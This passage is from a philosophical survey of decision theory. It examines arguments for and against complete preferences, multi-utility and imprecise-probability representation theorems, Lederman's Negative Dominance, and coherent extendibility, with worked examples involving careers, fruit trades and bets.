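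In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that Hammond's result is only about how we can describe an agent's behaviour, and doesn't show that she should have complete preferences when deciding what to do. Someone who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily may behave just like someone who is indifferent. That is right for a single pair of options. But to satisfy Hammond's conditions, the student would have to act as if she were indifferent in all her choices, and so always take the better-paid dancing career over medicine. She doesn't, so Hammond's argument counts against her, provided that she ought to satisfy consistency.

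### Swapping into a worse option

Another argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in her preferences can swap her way to something she considers worse. Suppose the student has the better-paid dancing career and we offer her medicine in exchange. She does not prefer her current career to medicine, so she may accept. We then offer her the original dancing career in exchange for medicine, and again she may accept. If she makes both swaps, she ends up dancing for a lower salary than she started with, which she considers worse, even though neither swap went against her preferences.

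This can't happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences if she never swaps something for an option she likes less. She would swap the better-paid dancing career for medicine only if she found medicine at least as good, and medicine for the original dancing career only if she found that career at least as good as medicine. By transitivity, she would then find the original dancing career at least as good as the better-paid one.

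The argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences, because the student's preferences permit the two swaps but give her no reason to make either. An agent who strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make each swap in the money pump.

She can also protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has turned down. If she has swapped the better-paid dancing career for medicine, she then refuses the original dancing career and becomes a doctor. She can follow this rule through any series of swaps, as long as her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she has turned down nothing better than what she has now. If the next offer isn't better than what she has, she can refuse it. If it is better, she can accept it, because any option better than the offer is also better than what she has now, so she hasn't turned it down.

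The rule conflicts with Hammond's consistency condition, since it makes her choice between medicine and the original dancing career depend on an earlier offer. Another student with the same preferences, who was never offered the better-paid dancing career, could choose either. A defender of consistency will object that an offer which is no longer available shouldn't matter. But the student who follows the rule ends up with a career that is no worse, by her own preferences, than any other she could have had. Since she can avoid a loss without ranking dancing against medicine, it is hard to see why the risk of loss should require her to rank them.

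In 2023 Elliott Thornley criticised writers on AI safety for appealing to "coherence theorems". These were supposed to show that an agent is liable to pursue strategies worse than others available to it unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley argued that no such theorem exists, because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid these strategies. A critic replied that any summary of a theorem in English leaves out some assumptions, and that completeness may be part of how a theorem defines preferences. The two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether leaving completeness out of the summary was a serious mistake.

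### Does "more" imply completeness?

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, start from the meaning of comparative words such as "better" and "healthier". They argue that if we can assess two things for some quality, then either one has more of it than the other or they have it equally. For example, "dancing is not as good a career as medicine" seems to imply that medicine is a better career than dancing. If the two careers could be incomparable, the first claim could be true and the second false.

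They also rely on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. Consider a list of careers as a clarinettist that differ only in salary, each paying $10 a year less than the one before. If the small-improvement argument works for one pair of neighbours on this list, it should work for every pair, so for each pair there should be a legal career that is incomparable with both. But some careers on the list are good and others are not, so somewhere a good one must be next to one that is not good. If the legal career for that pair is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not good. If it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

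Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, respond to the arguments that use this principle and defend the possibility of incomparable values. Anyone who rejects the principle has to explain why it seems so obvious. Dorr and colleagues think apparent cases of incomparability are really cases of vagueness, in which it is unclear which of two things is better.

These arguments are about value, and "prefer" is not a comparative word. In their 2021 paper, Dorr and colleagues connect the arguments to preference by claiming that to prefer x to y is to like x more than y. It sounds contradictory to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but does not prefer it. In Finnish, the natural way to say that one prefers tea to coffee is to say that one likes tea more. If they are right, everyone has complete preferences, including irrational people. Anyone who makes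 the small-improvement argument is then confusing having no preference with not knowing what one's preference is. The student may like medicine slightly more than the better-paid dancing career without being able to tell.

Philosophers who think of preferences as judgements can accept the claims about value and still resist this conclusion. The student may be sure that either one career is better or they are equally good, without judging which of these is true. Dorr and colleagues reply that we can prefer something without judging it to be better. Suppose she has middling confidence that medicine is much better than dancing, and is sure that dancing is at most slightly better than medicine. She could reasonably prefer medicine while unsure which career is better.

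Dorr and colleagues' view also implies that nobody can have intransitive preferences. If x is more pleasing than y and y is more pleasing than z, then x is more pleasing than z. The same holds for "likes more", which they link to preferring. Completeness and transitivity would then be facts about all agents instead of standards that distinguish rational ones, and the money pump would be an argument against preferences that nobody has. Dorr and colleagues recognise that most theorists think irrational people do have intransitive preferences. They suggest that those who can't accept complete preferences should question the link between preferring and liking more.

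Their conclusion is also limited to options the agent already has some preferences about. It gives Savage's cook no reason to form preferences about making a good six-egg omelette with a rotten egg. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone ranks all the prospects in the infinite domains the theorems require.

### A cost of leaving gaps

Incomplete preferences may still be harder to combine with expected utility than they first seem. Lederman gives the example of a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. We can describe her with two utility functions and say that she weakly prefers one prospect to another when both functions rank it at least as high. The table uses weights chosen to fit his example:

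| | Apples worth 3, oranges worth 1 | Apples worth 1, oranges worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4 apples, lose 2 oranges | 10 | −2 |
| Lose 2 apples, gain 4 oranges | −2 | 10 |
| An even chance of either trade | 4 | 4 |
| No trade | 0 | 0 |

The two functions rank each trade differently relative to no trade, so she has no preference in either case. But both functions give the lottery an expected utility of 4, so she strictly prefers it to no trade, even though she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to what she already has.

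Lederman proposes an axiom called Negative Dominance, which requires that if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, she strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. If preferences are complete, the axiom is hard to dispute, because it only requires that a lottery be at least as good as another if its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best. But Lederman proves that if preferences are incomplete on a rich enough domain, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, given some other plausible axioms. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

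We could instead keep independence and accept the consumer's preference for the lottery. Each trade gives her more fruit than it takes away, and an even chance of the two trades gives her an expected gain in both apples and oranges, so she can approve of the lottery without deciding how many oranges an apple is worth. But once she knows which trade she got, she can't say it was better than no trade. An agent with complete preferences never has to choose between independence and Negative Dominance.

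### How completeness can enter unnoticed

Someone who doubts completeness can't always avoid it by deleting it from a list of axioms, because the remaining axioms may imply it.

A definition can introduce completeness. If we start from strict preference and define indifference as its absence, as Fishburn does, we count any gap as indifference. The gap then appears as a violation of negative transitivity, the condition that if the agent doesn't prefer x to y and doesn't prefer y to z, she doesn't prefer x to z. The student violates this condition because she doesn't prefer the better-paid dancing career to medicine, or medicine to the original dancing career, but does prefer the better-paid dancing career to the original one. Requiring negative transitivity therefore has the same effect as requiring completeness.

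Continuity can bring completeness in less visibly, because theorists use that name for two different conditions:

- **Closed weak preference:** if the agent weakly prefers each of a series of prospects to x, and the series approaches a limit, she weakly prefers the limit to x. The same holds if she weakly prefers x to each of them.
- **Open strict preference:** if she strictly prefers x to y, she also strictly prefers anything close enough to x to y, and x to anything close enough to y.

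If preferences are complete, the two conditions are equivalent, because the prospects strictly better than x are exactly those that are not weakly worse than x. The set of strictly better prospects is therefore open exactly when the set of weakly worse prospects is closed.

David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that an agent's preferences over a connected domain must be complete if weak preference is closed and strict preference is open. A domain is connected if we can't divide it into two non-empty parts, neither of which contains prospects arbitrarily close to the other. The theorem also assumes that weak preference is transitive, that the agent weakly prefers every prospect to itself, and that she strictly prefers at least one prospect to another.

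In 2011 Juan Dubra proved a related result for lotteries. He assumed independence in addition to Schmeidler's assumptions about transitivity and strict preference, and considered three conditions:

- Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom, which requires certain sets of weights to be closed.
- An Archimedean axiom, which requires that if the agent strictly prefers p to q, then for any lottery r she still prefers p to q after we replace a small enough share of p with r.
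- Completeness.

Any two of these conditions imply the remaining one.

To see how a gap breaks one of them, suppose that a traveller has two utility functions, which determine her preferences just as they do for Lederman's consumer. Both give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, but one gives Bangkok 0.7 and the other gives it 0.8. We offer her Bangkok or a gamble that leads to Cardiff or Amsterdam:

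| Chance of Cardiff | When Bangkok is worth 0.7 | When Bangkok is worth 0.8 | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Gamble is better | Gamble is better | Gamble |
| 0.80 | Gamble is better | Equal | Gamble |
| 0.79 | Gamble is better | Bangkok is better | None |
| 0.71 | Gamble is better | Bangkok is better | None |
| 0.70 | Equal | Bangkok is better | Bangkok |
| 0.65 | Bangkok is better | Bangkok is better | Bangkok |

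She satisfies Herstein and Milnor's axiom. She weakly prefers the gamble when the chance of Cardiff is 0.8 or more, and weakly prefers Bangkok when it is 0.7 or less, so each set of chances includes its endpoints. But she violates the Archimedean axiom. She strictly prefers the gamble to Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is 0.8, but if we replace even a tiny share of this gamble with Amsterdam, the chance falls below 0.8 and she no longer has a preference.

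We could change her preferences so that she strictly prefers a prospect only when both functions rank it strictly higher, and has no preference when they rank the prospects in opposite orders or only one ranks them equally. She would then have no preference at 0.8, and the Archimedean axiom would hold. But she would violate Herstein and Milnor's axiom, because she would weakly prefer the gamble at every chance above 0.8 but not at 0.8 itself.

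The general argument is similar. Suppose that v and w are incomparable lotteries and that both are better than y. Move from y to v by giving v more and more weight in a mixture. At first, the mixtures are worse than both v and w, but the last mixture is v itself, which is not worse than v. Since strict preference is open, there is a first mixture, z, that is not worse than both. Since weak preference is closed, v and w are each at least as good as z. So z is exactly as good as v or w, and by transitivity v and w are comparable after all. The same argument works in the other direction if v and w are both worse than some lottery, and Schmeidler's assumptions ensure that one of these cases holds.

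Gorno and Rivello show how an agent whose strict preference isn't open can change her mind abruptly. Ann has $1 to spend and values q₁ units of good 1 and q₂ units of good 2 by two functions, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. Good 1 costs $1, and good 2 costs slightly more. If she spends everything on good 1, she gets 1 from the first function. No other affordable purchase gives her as much, so she doesn't prefer any of them. When the price of good 2 falls to $1, one unit of it gives her 1 from the first function and 2 from the second, whereas one unit of good 1 gives her 1 from both. She now strictly prefers good 2, although buying good 1 was acceptable when good 2 cost any more than $1, however close the price was.

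This may be inconvenient for an economist who wants choices to vary smoothly with prices, but it is a weak reason to demand that the student rank dancing against medicine. The two continuity conditions differ only at the edge of a gap and, as with lexicographic preferences, no finite set of choices could show which one the student violates. The theorems also depend on a rich domain. If the traveller has only three holidays to compare, no holiday is arbitrarily close to another, so both conditions hold trivially and she can leave any pair unranked. Once we add all the lotteries, she must either rank every pair or violate one of the conditions.

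## What can be shown when preferences are incomplete or the domain is sparse?

A single utility function can't exactly represent a ranking with gaps, because any two numbers are comparable. But an agent who can't rank dancing against medicine may still satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, and these axioms are enough for some weaker representation theorems. Some of these theorems use a single function, which doesn't show where the gaps are, while others preserve the gaps by using a set of functions.

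### One function that fills the gaps

In 1962 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about an agent who ranks lotteries over finitely many prizes but may leave some pairs unranked. If her preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak continuity condition, there is a function u, linear in the chances of the prizes, such that

if A ≻ B, then u(A) > u(B), and if A ∼ B, then u(A) = u(B).

The implications don't hold in reverse. Suppose u assigns 0 to the student's original dancing career and 1 to the better-paid one. She doesn't rank medicine against either, so u can assign it −3, ½ or 8. A value of ½ puts medicine between the two dancing careers, although she has no such ranking. We therefore can't tell from u which pairs of options she ranks.

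A similar result holds for prospects without risk. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal 2025) cites Szpilrajn's extension theorem, which says that we can always extend a partial ranking to a complete one. Aumann also needs a continuity condition because his function must be linear. Without it, the result fails for the agent who puts survival before any amount of money. Her preferences are complete, so a function of Aumann's kind would represent them exactly, but no linear function does.

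Aumann's function can still guide choices. If an option has the highest u of those available, the agent prefers none of the others to it, since anything she preferred would have a higher u. But she may prefer none of the alternatives to an option even if that option does not have the highest value under any such function. Lederman's consumer can gain four apples for two oranges, gain four oranges for two apples, or make no trade, and she prefers neither trade to making none. Suppose u values each apple at a and each orange at b, both positive. The trades then change u by 4a − 2b and 4b − 2a. These add up to 2a + 2b, so at least one of them is positive, and that trade has a higher u than making no trade.

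### Sets of functions that must agree

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published a theorem in 2004 that keeps the gaps. It gives a multi-utility representation, which is a set of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers A to B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility as B. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, sets out the axioms:

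- **Preorder:** weak preference is transitive, and the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never creates, removes or reverses a weak preference between them.
- **Continuity:** if two sequences of lotteries approach the limits p and q, and she weakly prefers each member of the first sequence to the matching member of the second, then she weakly prefers p to q.

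Two functions are enough to describe the student:

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Dancing | 6 | 4 |
| Dancing, slightly better paid | 7 | 5 |
| Dancing, very well paid | 10 | 9 |
| Medicine | 4 | 8 |

The first function ranks dancing above medicine and the second ranks it below, so she has no preference between them. A slight raise for dancing changes neither ranking, so she still has no preference, although she prefers dancing with the raise to dancing at the original salary. Both functions rank dancing at a very high salary above medicine. If dancing gives her a chance p of the very high salary and otherwise the original one, the second function gives this lottery a value of 4 + 5p. She therefore prefers it to medicine when p is at least 0.8.

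We can get a function of Aumann's kind by averaging the two columns. The average gives medicine 6 and the original dancing career 5, so it ranks medicine higher even though the student's preferences leave the two unranked. The second function alone is not of Aumann's kind. When p is 0.8, it gives the lottery and medicine the same value, but the student strictly prefers the lottery because the first function ranks it higher. Any average that gives both functions positive weight respects all her strict preferences.

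The set is not unique. We can add the average of the two functions without changing any preference, because the average ranks one option above another whenever both functions do. We can also multiply either function by a positive number or add a constant to it. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same functions from both. We can't drop the second function, though, because the first alone would imply that the student prefers dancing to medicine. The theorem doesn't define what it would mean for one function to matter more to her than the other.

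### How the proof uses the lotteries

*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) explains the proof geometrically. Replacing one lottery with another shifts probability between prizes. A shift is favourable if the agent weakly prefers the new lottery to the original. Independence implies that whether a shift is favourable doesn't depend on the original lottery or the size of the shift. Transitivity implies that two favourable shifts combine into another. The favourable shifts therefore form a wedge that narrows to a point at "no change", and continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges.

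For any shift outside the wedge, we can pass a flat boundary through the point with the wedge on one side and the shift strictly on the other. Each such boundary corresponds to a utility function that gives every favourable shift a value of at least zero and the outside shift a negative value. Collecting a function for every shift outside the wedge gives us the whole set. If the agent's preferences are complete, the wedge fills half the space and only one boundary is possible, so we get von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility function.

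The proof combines shifts freely, so it needs a domain with all the lotteries. On a sparse domain, an agent can satisfy simple axioms and still lack even this weaker kind of representation. The traveller who bets on the five horses strictly prefers four bets to four others, but any pair of a probability function and a utility function gives both groups the same total expected utility. If every pair in a set ranked each preferred bet at least as high as its alternative, every pair would have to rank the two bets equally in all four comparisons. The set would then represent her as indifferent, which contradicts her strict preferences.

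Even without completeness, we still need assumptions about the domain, including the number of prizes. Leonetti considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, and shows that the three axioms guarantee a multi-utility representation if the set of all prizes is countable. If the set is uncountable, some preferences satisfy the axioms but have no such representation. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers some uncountable sets, but it requires the prizes to form a compact space and uses a stronger continuity axiom. Lederman points out that the known conditions for a multi-utility theorem don't cover his consumer, who may have any amounts of apples and oranges, however large.

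### Uncertain beliefs

The gaps in the student's preferences come from her values, but in 1986 Truman Bewley proposed a theory for agents whose gaps come from their beliefs. Such an agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions, and she prefers one act to another only if the first has a higher expected utility according to every probability function in the set.

The bread distributor could be an agent of this kind. Suppose his utilities equal his profits in dollars, and his probabilities for rain range from 0.57 to 0.59. The expected utilities are:

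| | Rain at 0.57 | Rain at 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 800 | 21.15 | 21.05 |
| Order 700 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| Order 900 | 21.09 | 20.90 |

We need to check only the ends of the range, because the expected utilities change at a constant rate between them. He prefers 800 loaves to either alternative, but has no preference between 700 and 900. If his probabilities ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, he would have no preference between any two orders. Bewley adds that such a person keeps his current plan until he has an alternative he prefers, so a distributor with a standing order for 700 loaves would keep it.

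If both beliefs and values are uncertain, combining every probability in one set with every utility in another can lose some of the agent's preferences. Nau discusses an example by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane with a best prize (utility 1), a worst prize (utility 0) and a middle prize. Suppose the agent wavers between two views. On the first, rain has a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize has a utility of 0.1. On the second, the probability is 0.3 and the utility is 0.4. She strictly prefers the middle prize to a bet that yields the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, because the two have equal expected utility on the first view and the middle prize is better on the second. If we also combined the second view's probability with the first view's utility, the bet would be better on that combination and her preference would disappear. Nau therefore uses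 a set of probability-utility pairs.

Pairs of a probability and a utility function are harder to handle than utility functions alone, because the average of two pairs may not be such a pair. On the first view, the middle prize contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to expected utility in rain and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in dry weather. On the second, it contributes 0.12 and 0.28. The averages are 0.065 and 0.185, and the average probability of rain is 0.2. Dividing by the probabilities gives the prize a utility of 0.065/0.2 = 0.325 in rain and 0.185/0.8 ≈ 0.231 in dry weather. The average agrees with all the agent's preferences, but it makes the prize's utility depend on the weather.

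Nau removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and finds that the rest guarantee a set of functions whose utilities may vary with the state. At least one of these functions, but not necessarily all, is a genuine pair of a probability and a state-independent utility. The axiom meant to make utilities the same in every state takes a preference between two constant lotteries given one event and extends it to other events. An agent with many gaps in its preferences may have few such preferences to extend, and the axiom is then too weak to rule out state-dependent utilities.

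In one of Nau's examples, there are three states, each with a probability of at least 0.1. A lottery X yields the worst prize in the first state, the middle prize in the second and the best prize in the third. The agent weakly prefers X to an even chance of the best prize (and otherwise the worst). Let u be the utility of the middle prize, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the first two states. Two further preferences require that

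U(X) − 0.5 ≥ p₁(0.9 − u)

U(X) − 0.5 ≥ p₂(u − 0.1).

The middle prize can't have a utility both above 0.9 and below 0.1, so at least one of the right-hand sides is positive. Every pair that fits her preferences therefore makes X worth more than 0.5, and Nau calculates that the lowest possible value is about 0.564. But the axioms don't require her to prefer X to a 0.55 chance of the best prize.

Nau closes this gap with a stronger axiom. The axiom extends a preference between constant lotteries to other events, adjusting for the events' probabilities, even when the preference appears only within a mixture with other lotteries. A set of pairs then represents the agent's preferences. The domain is as rich as Anscombe and Aumann's, since it contains every function from states to lotteries over the prizes.

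### Independence against Negative Dominance

All these theorems assume independence, which Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance challenges. His consumer violates the axiom if she prefers an even chance of the two trades to no trade, because she prefers neither trade to what she has. She could avoid this preference by not valuing a lottery at the average amount of fruit it yields, but Lederman's main theorem shows that she would still violate Negative Dominance if she kept independence.

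In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2024) makes the argument about a collector of those two items, and we can use the same numbers for fruit. Suppose the consumer doesn't mind risk when only one kind of fruit is at stake. Then an even chance of gaining or losing four apples is exactly as good as no trade, and the same is true of four oranges. In the table, (4, −2) means she gains four apples and loses two oranges, and the outcomes of each lottery are equally probable.

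| Lottery | Possible outcomes | Compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4), (0, −4) | Exactly as good |
| Second | (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4), (4, −4) | Better |
| Third | (4, −2), (−2, 4) | Better |

The first lottery is an even mixture of the apple gamble and the orange gamble, so by independence it is exactly as good as no trade. The second adds four oranges to one of the losses and four apples to the other, so it is better than the first. Two of its outcomes, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, and an even chance of them is exactly as good as (4, −2). In the same way, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is exactly as good as (−2, 4). By independence, the third lottery is exactly as good as the second. So the consumer must prefer the third lottery to no trade, although she prefers neither of its outcomes to no trade.

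The argument requires a rich domain that includes all the outcomes in the table and the lotteries that connect them. If the domain contains only the two trades, no trade, and a lottery with an even chance of each trade, the consumer can leave all four options unranked without violating either principle.

She doesn't have to be neutral about risk, though. Lederman proves that the conflict remains if each gamble on a single fruit is exactly as good as some sure amount between its outcomes, and any such intermediate amount is exactly as good as some gamble between a larger and a smaller amount. Without any assumption about single fruits, independence and Negative Dominance are compatible. He shows this with a set that contains every utility function on which more fruit is never worse. But if she required all those functions to agree before preferring one option to another, she couldn't prefer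 even a gamble as favorable as an even chance of gaining a hundred apples or losing one. One of the functions assigns 1 to having at least her present amount of each fruit and 0 to having less of either, so it ranks keeping what she has above the gamble.

The best-known puzzle about incomplete preferences, which Caspar Hare published in 2010, doesn't settle the matter. A coin toss decides the student's career. One ticket gives her the original dancing career on heads and medicine on tails. Another gives her better-paid medicine on heads and better-paid dancing on tails. Suppose she has no preference between the two careers, even when one pays slightly more. Then, however the coin lands, she has no preference between the tickets' outcomes, yet the second ticket gives her the same chance of each career, with higher pay. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer the second ticket, because she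 prefers better-paid dancing to the original dancing career. So someone who thinks she should take the second ticket can still consistently take either view of the consumer's lottery.

### The defence of independence

A simple argument supports independence. Suppose the agent compares a coin toss between playing A and playing C with a coin toss between playing B and playing C. The two tosses differ only in that one offers A where the other offers B, so she should rank them as she ranks A and B. Lederman finds this argument appealing, and adds that independence lets us use the theory of sets of utility functions, which is powerful and easy to use.

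However, the consumer's preference for the lottery is hard to explain. When she can choose either trade or no trade, she may keep what she has. If we replace the two trades with a coin toss between them, independence requires her to accept it. Yet she doesn't care about coin tosses in themselves, and she will end up with one of the trades she was free to decline. The expected gain of one apple and one orange doesn't fully answer this, because the average ignores how the fruit is distributed between the outcomes. A coin toss that yields four of each fruit or takes two of each has the same average, but one of its outcomes, unlike either trade, is clearly better than no trade.

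Lederman concludes that defenders of independence must allow the consumer to value a feature of the whole lottery that none of its outcomes has. He suggests that this would make sense if there were a correct exchange rate between apples and oranges but it was vague what the rate is. Whatever the rate, the lottery is worth half the combined value of the two trades, or a + b, which is positive. So the lottery is definitely better than no trade, even though neither trade is. This explanation is available to philosophers who think that apparent incomparability is really vagueness, as Dorr and colleagues do. It won't help those who think there is no correct exchange rate, who have the most reason to defend incomplete preferences.

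Giving up independence also creates problems. In Lederman's alternative theory, the consumer values a lottery at its average if she can rank all its possible outcomes against each other, and she prefers one lottery to another if the first stochastically dominates the second, meaning roughly that it gives better chances of better outcomes. The theory is consistent with Negative Dominance. But she finds the apple gamble and the orange gamble each exactly as good as no trade, yet isn't indifferent between no trade and an even mixture of the two. Lederman has no explanation for this, and hasn't found a simple formula for the preferences his theory allows. For now, a theorist who wants a numerical representation of incomplete preferences has good reason to keep independence and accept the odd preference for the lottery.

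### Coherent extendibility

The theorems so far drop completeness but keep a rich domain, while another proposal also allows the domain to be sparse. In 1983 Mark Kaplan and Richard Jeffrey each suggested that a rational agent need not have all the preferences that decision theory describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Jeffrey with the idea that her preferences must instead be coherently extendible. James Joyce later used this idea to reinterpret structure axioms.

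For any representation theorem, an agent's preferences are coherently extendible if some ranking of a larger domain satisfies all the theorem's axioms, keeps every weak preference she has, and keeps every strict preference strict. Without the last condition, this requirement would exclude nobody, because we could extend even cyclic preferences by making the agent indifferent between everything.

There are usually many extensions. Suppose the distributor ranks 800 loaves first, 700 second and 900 last. If his utilities equal his profits in dollars, any probability of rain between 0.579 and 0.6 gives an extension, which we build with a spinner as before. If we also let his utilities vary, some extensions give rain a probability of 0.1 and others 0.9. We can attribute the whole set of extensions to him instead of choosing one, and treat him as committed only to what they all share.

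The extensions in the set may all agree on preferences he doesn't have. With utilities fixed in dollars, every extension ranks a bet on rain above a bet against it, even though he may never have thought about such bets. Coherent extendibility forbids him to prefer the bet against rain, but it doesn't require him to prefer the bet on rain. Nau reports that Seidenfeld has suggested a stronger principle, which requires an agent to have a preference whenever the axioms and her existing preferences rule out the contrary. Without any new axiom, this principle would require the agent in Nau's example to prefer X to a 0.55 chance of the best prize. But it would also require her to notice every consequence of her preferences, which is much more demanding than avoiding conflicts among them.

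An agent's preferences can satisfy every axiom except completeness and still have no extension. Suppose the agent who wavers between two views of the rain and the middle prize strictly prefers one option to another exactly when both views give it a higher expected utility. Only these two probability-utility pairs fit her preferences. Seidenfeld and colleagues then add a strict preference for a 0.4 chance of the best prize over the middle prize, and another for the middle prize over a 0.1 chance of the best prize. The second view values the middle prize at exactly 0.4 and the first at exactly 0.1, so each view is indifferent between two options that she ranks strictly. The enlarged preferences satisfy all their axioms, but no probability-utility pair fits them. The failure is slight, since some functions whose utilities hardly vary with the state do fit, but it shows that coherent extendibility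 does not follow from the other axioms.

### Does extendibility argue for expected utility?

On a finite domain, an agent's preferences are coherently extendible to Savage's axioms exactly when some probabilities and utilities fit them. If there is an extension, Savage's theorem gives it a probability function and a utility function, which also fit the agent's original preferences. Conversely, if some probabilities and utilities fit her preferences, we can build an extension as we did for the distributor, adding a better prize if she is indifferent between all the existing ones.

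This makes it hard to use coherent extendibility as a premise in an argument for expected utility. The argument is meant to show that a rational agent's preferences fit some probabilities and utilities. The premise that they must be extendible is equivalent to that conclusion, so someone who doubts the conclusion can doubt the premise for the same reasons. When the premises were transitivity, completeness and independence, we could at least consider them one at a time.

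Suppose the distributor finds bets on and against rain equally good but, being averse to ambiguity, prefers a known ½ chance of the same prize to either. His preferences can't be extended to satisfy Savage's axioms or Anscombe and Aumann's. But they can be extended to satisfy Schmeidler's weaker axioms, with rain and no rain each given a weight of 0.4. So whether his preferences are extendible depends on whether we require independence, and extendibility gives us no reason to require it.

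Defenders can reply that an equivalence need not make an argument viciously circular. Someone may accept each axiom as a standard for an agent with complete preferences, and ask what this implies for an agent with incomplete ones. Coherent extendibility is a natural answer. If her preferences have no coherent extension, then however she completes them, she will have to violate an axiom or give up a preference she already has. We judge beliefs similarly. Nobody needs an opinion about every sentence, but a set of beliefs is defective if no complete and consistent set contains it.

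The comparison with logic supports a limited use of the requirement. Someone who already accepts Savage's rationality axioms can use it to explain why the distributor is not at fault for having only two states and three options, and to answer the complaint that nobody ranks infinitely many acts. The requirement doesn't help persuade someone who rejects one of those axioms.

### An ordering that cannot be extended

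The traveller's ranking of the five horses is a harder test, because it satisfies transitivity, additivity and completeness on her own domain. No probability function fits her ranking, so no extension of it can satisfy Savage's axioms, and adding a fair coin is enough to reveal the conflict. She is therefore irrational by the standard of coherent extendibility, although she violates none of the simple axioms.

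One might object, in the spirit of Suppes and Snow, that this judges her by preferences she doesn't have. If she never considers the coin, she may never encounter a problem.

The conflict is already present in her four judgements, and the coin only makes it easier to see. The first three are extendible on their own, and every extension ranks "2 or 5" as more likely than "1, 3 or 4". Her mistake is to add the opposite judgement. If she had left that pair unranked, her judgements would have violated completeness but remained extendible.

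This reply is persuasive if we already think that comparisons of likelihood should add up as probabilities do. Someone who thinks of them as rough judgements that don't measure any quantity can accept that no probabilities fit the four judgements and deny that anything is wrong. The defender can also argue that a coin toss, unlike a miraculous omelette, is easy to consider, and that the agent would have to give something up once she considered it. This supports requiring her to revise her judgements when she considers the coin, but it is less clear that she is irrational before then.

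### Agents who reject every completion

The student's preferences may have a gap because she hasn't made up her mind between dancing and medicine. A completion then describes one way she could decide. But she may instead have thought carefully and concluded that neither is at least as good as the other. Every completion then contains a comparison she thinks is mistaken, and it seems strange to judge her by whether she could adopt a ranking she has good reason to reject.

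A defender can answer that coherent extendibility uses a completion only to test whether the agent's existing preferences conflict. She doesn't have to adopt the completion, or even regard it as acceptable. Logicians show that a theory is consistent by describing a situation in which it would be true, without having to believe that the situation is real. Similarly, a completion that ranks medicine above both dancing careers shows that her preference for the higher salary is consistent with the axioms, whatever she thinks of medicine.

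The answer works as long as we use completions only as a test. It doesn't justify treating their agreement as binding on the consumer. Every completion that gives apples and oranges fixed positive values ranks her lottery above no trade, because it has an exchange rate at which one of the trades is worth making. But if she is convinced that no exchange rate is correct, the completions' agreement gives her little reason to accept the lottery.

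Coherent extendibility doesn't require her to accept it. In Lederman's alternative theory, her existing preferences all fit a function that assigns a value of 1 to each apple and each orange, so they have a complete extension that satisfies independence. She violates independence only by lacking some preferences, which the extension adds. Extendibility is therefore weaker than the axioms for a multi-utility representation, and it is compatible with Negative Dominance. The conflict returns only if a principle like Seidenfeld's requires her to have the preferences that all the completions share.

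The same issue arises for choices. Lederman discusses a rule by Isaac Levi that permits an option only if it is best according to at least one of the agent's ways of valuing things. Suppose the consumer's ways of valuing things are all the possible exchange rates. The rule lets her decline either trade when it is the only one offered, but when both are offered she must accept one, because at every exchange rate at least one of them is better than not trading. Lederman finds this implausible, since the consumer may decline each trade on its own. Someone who thinks one of the exchange rates must be right could accept the result, but an agent who rejects them all can keep her fruit and still have coherently extendible preferences.

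## How does the choice of domain change what a theorem shows?

Coherent extendibility excuses an agent from ranking a rich domain herself, but it still judges her by whether her preferences could fit into one, and theorists disagree about what that domain should contain. The four main theorems compare as follows:

| | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Anscombe–Aumann | Savage | Jeffrey–Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
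| Prospects | Lotteries over prizes | Acts that yield a lottery in each state | Acts that yield a consequence in each state | Propositions |
| What the theorem presupposes | Numerical chances, and every mixture of lotteries | Numerical chances, a division into states and prizes, and every act | A division into states and consequences, constant acts, spliced acts, and endlessly divisible states | A complete, atomless Boolean algebra |
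| What it derives | Utility | Probability of states, and utility | Probability and utility | Probability and desirability |
| Uniqueness | Utility up to zero and unit | Probability exactly, utility up to zero and unit | Probability exactly, utility up to zero and unit | Both only up to Bolker's transformation, unless desirability has no limit in either direction |
| Who meets the structural demands | Someone who ranks all lotteries over her prizes, however fine the chances | Someone who ranks every assignment of lotteries to states, of which there may be only two | Someone who ranks all acts over infinitely many states, including impossible acts | Someone who ranks ever more specific propositions without end, but only possible ones |

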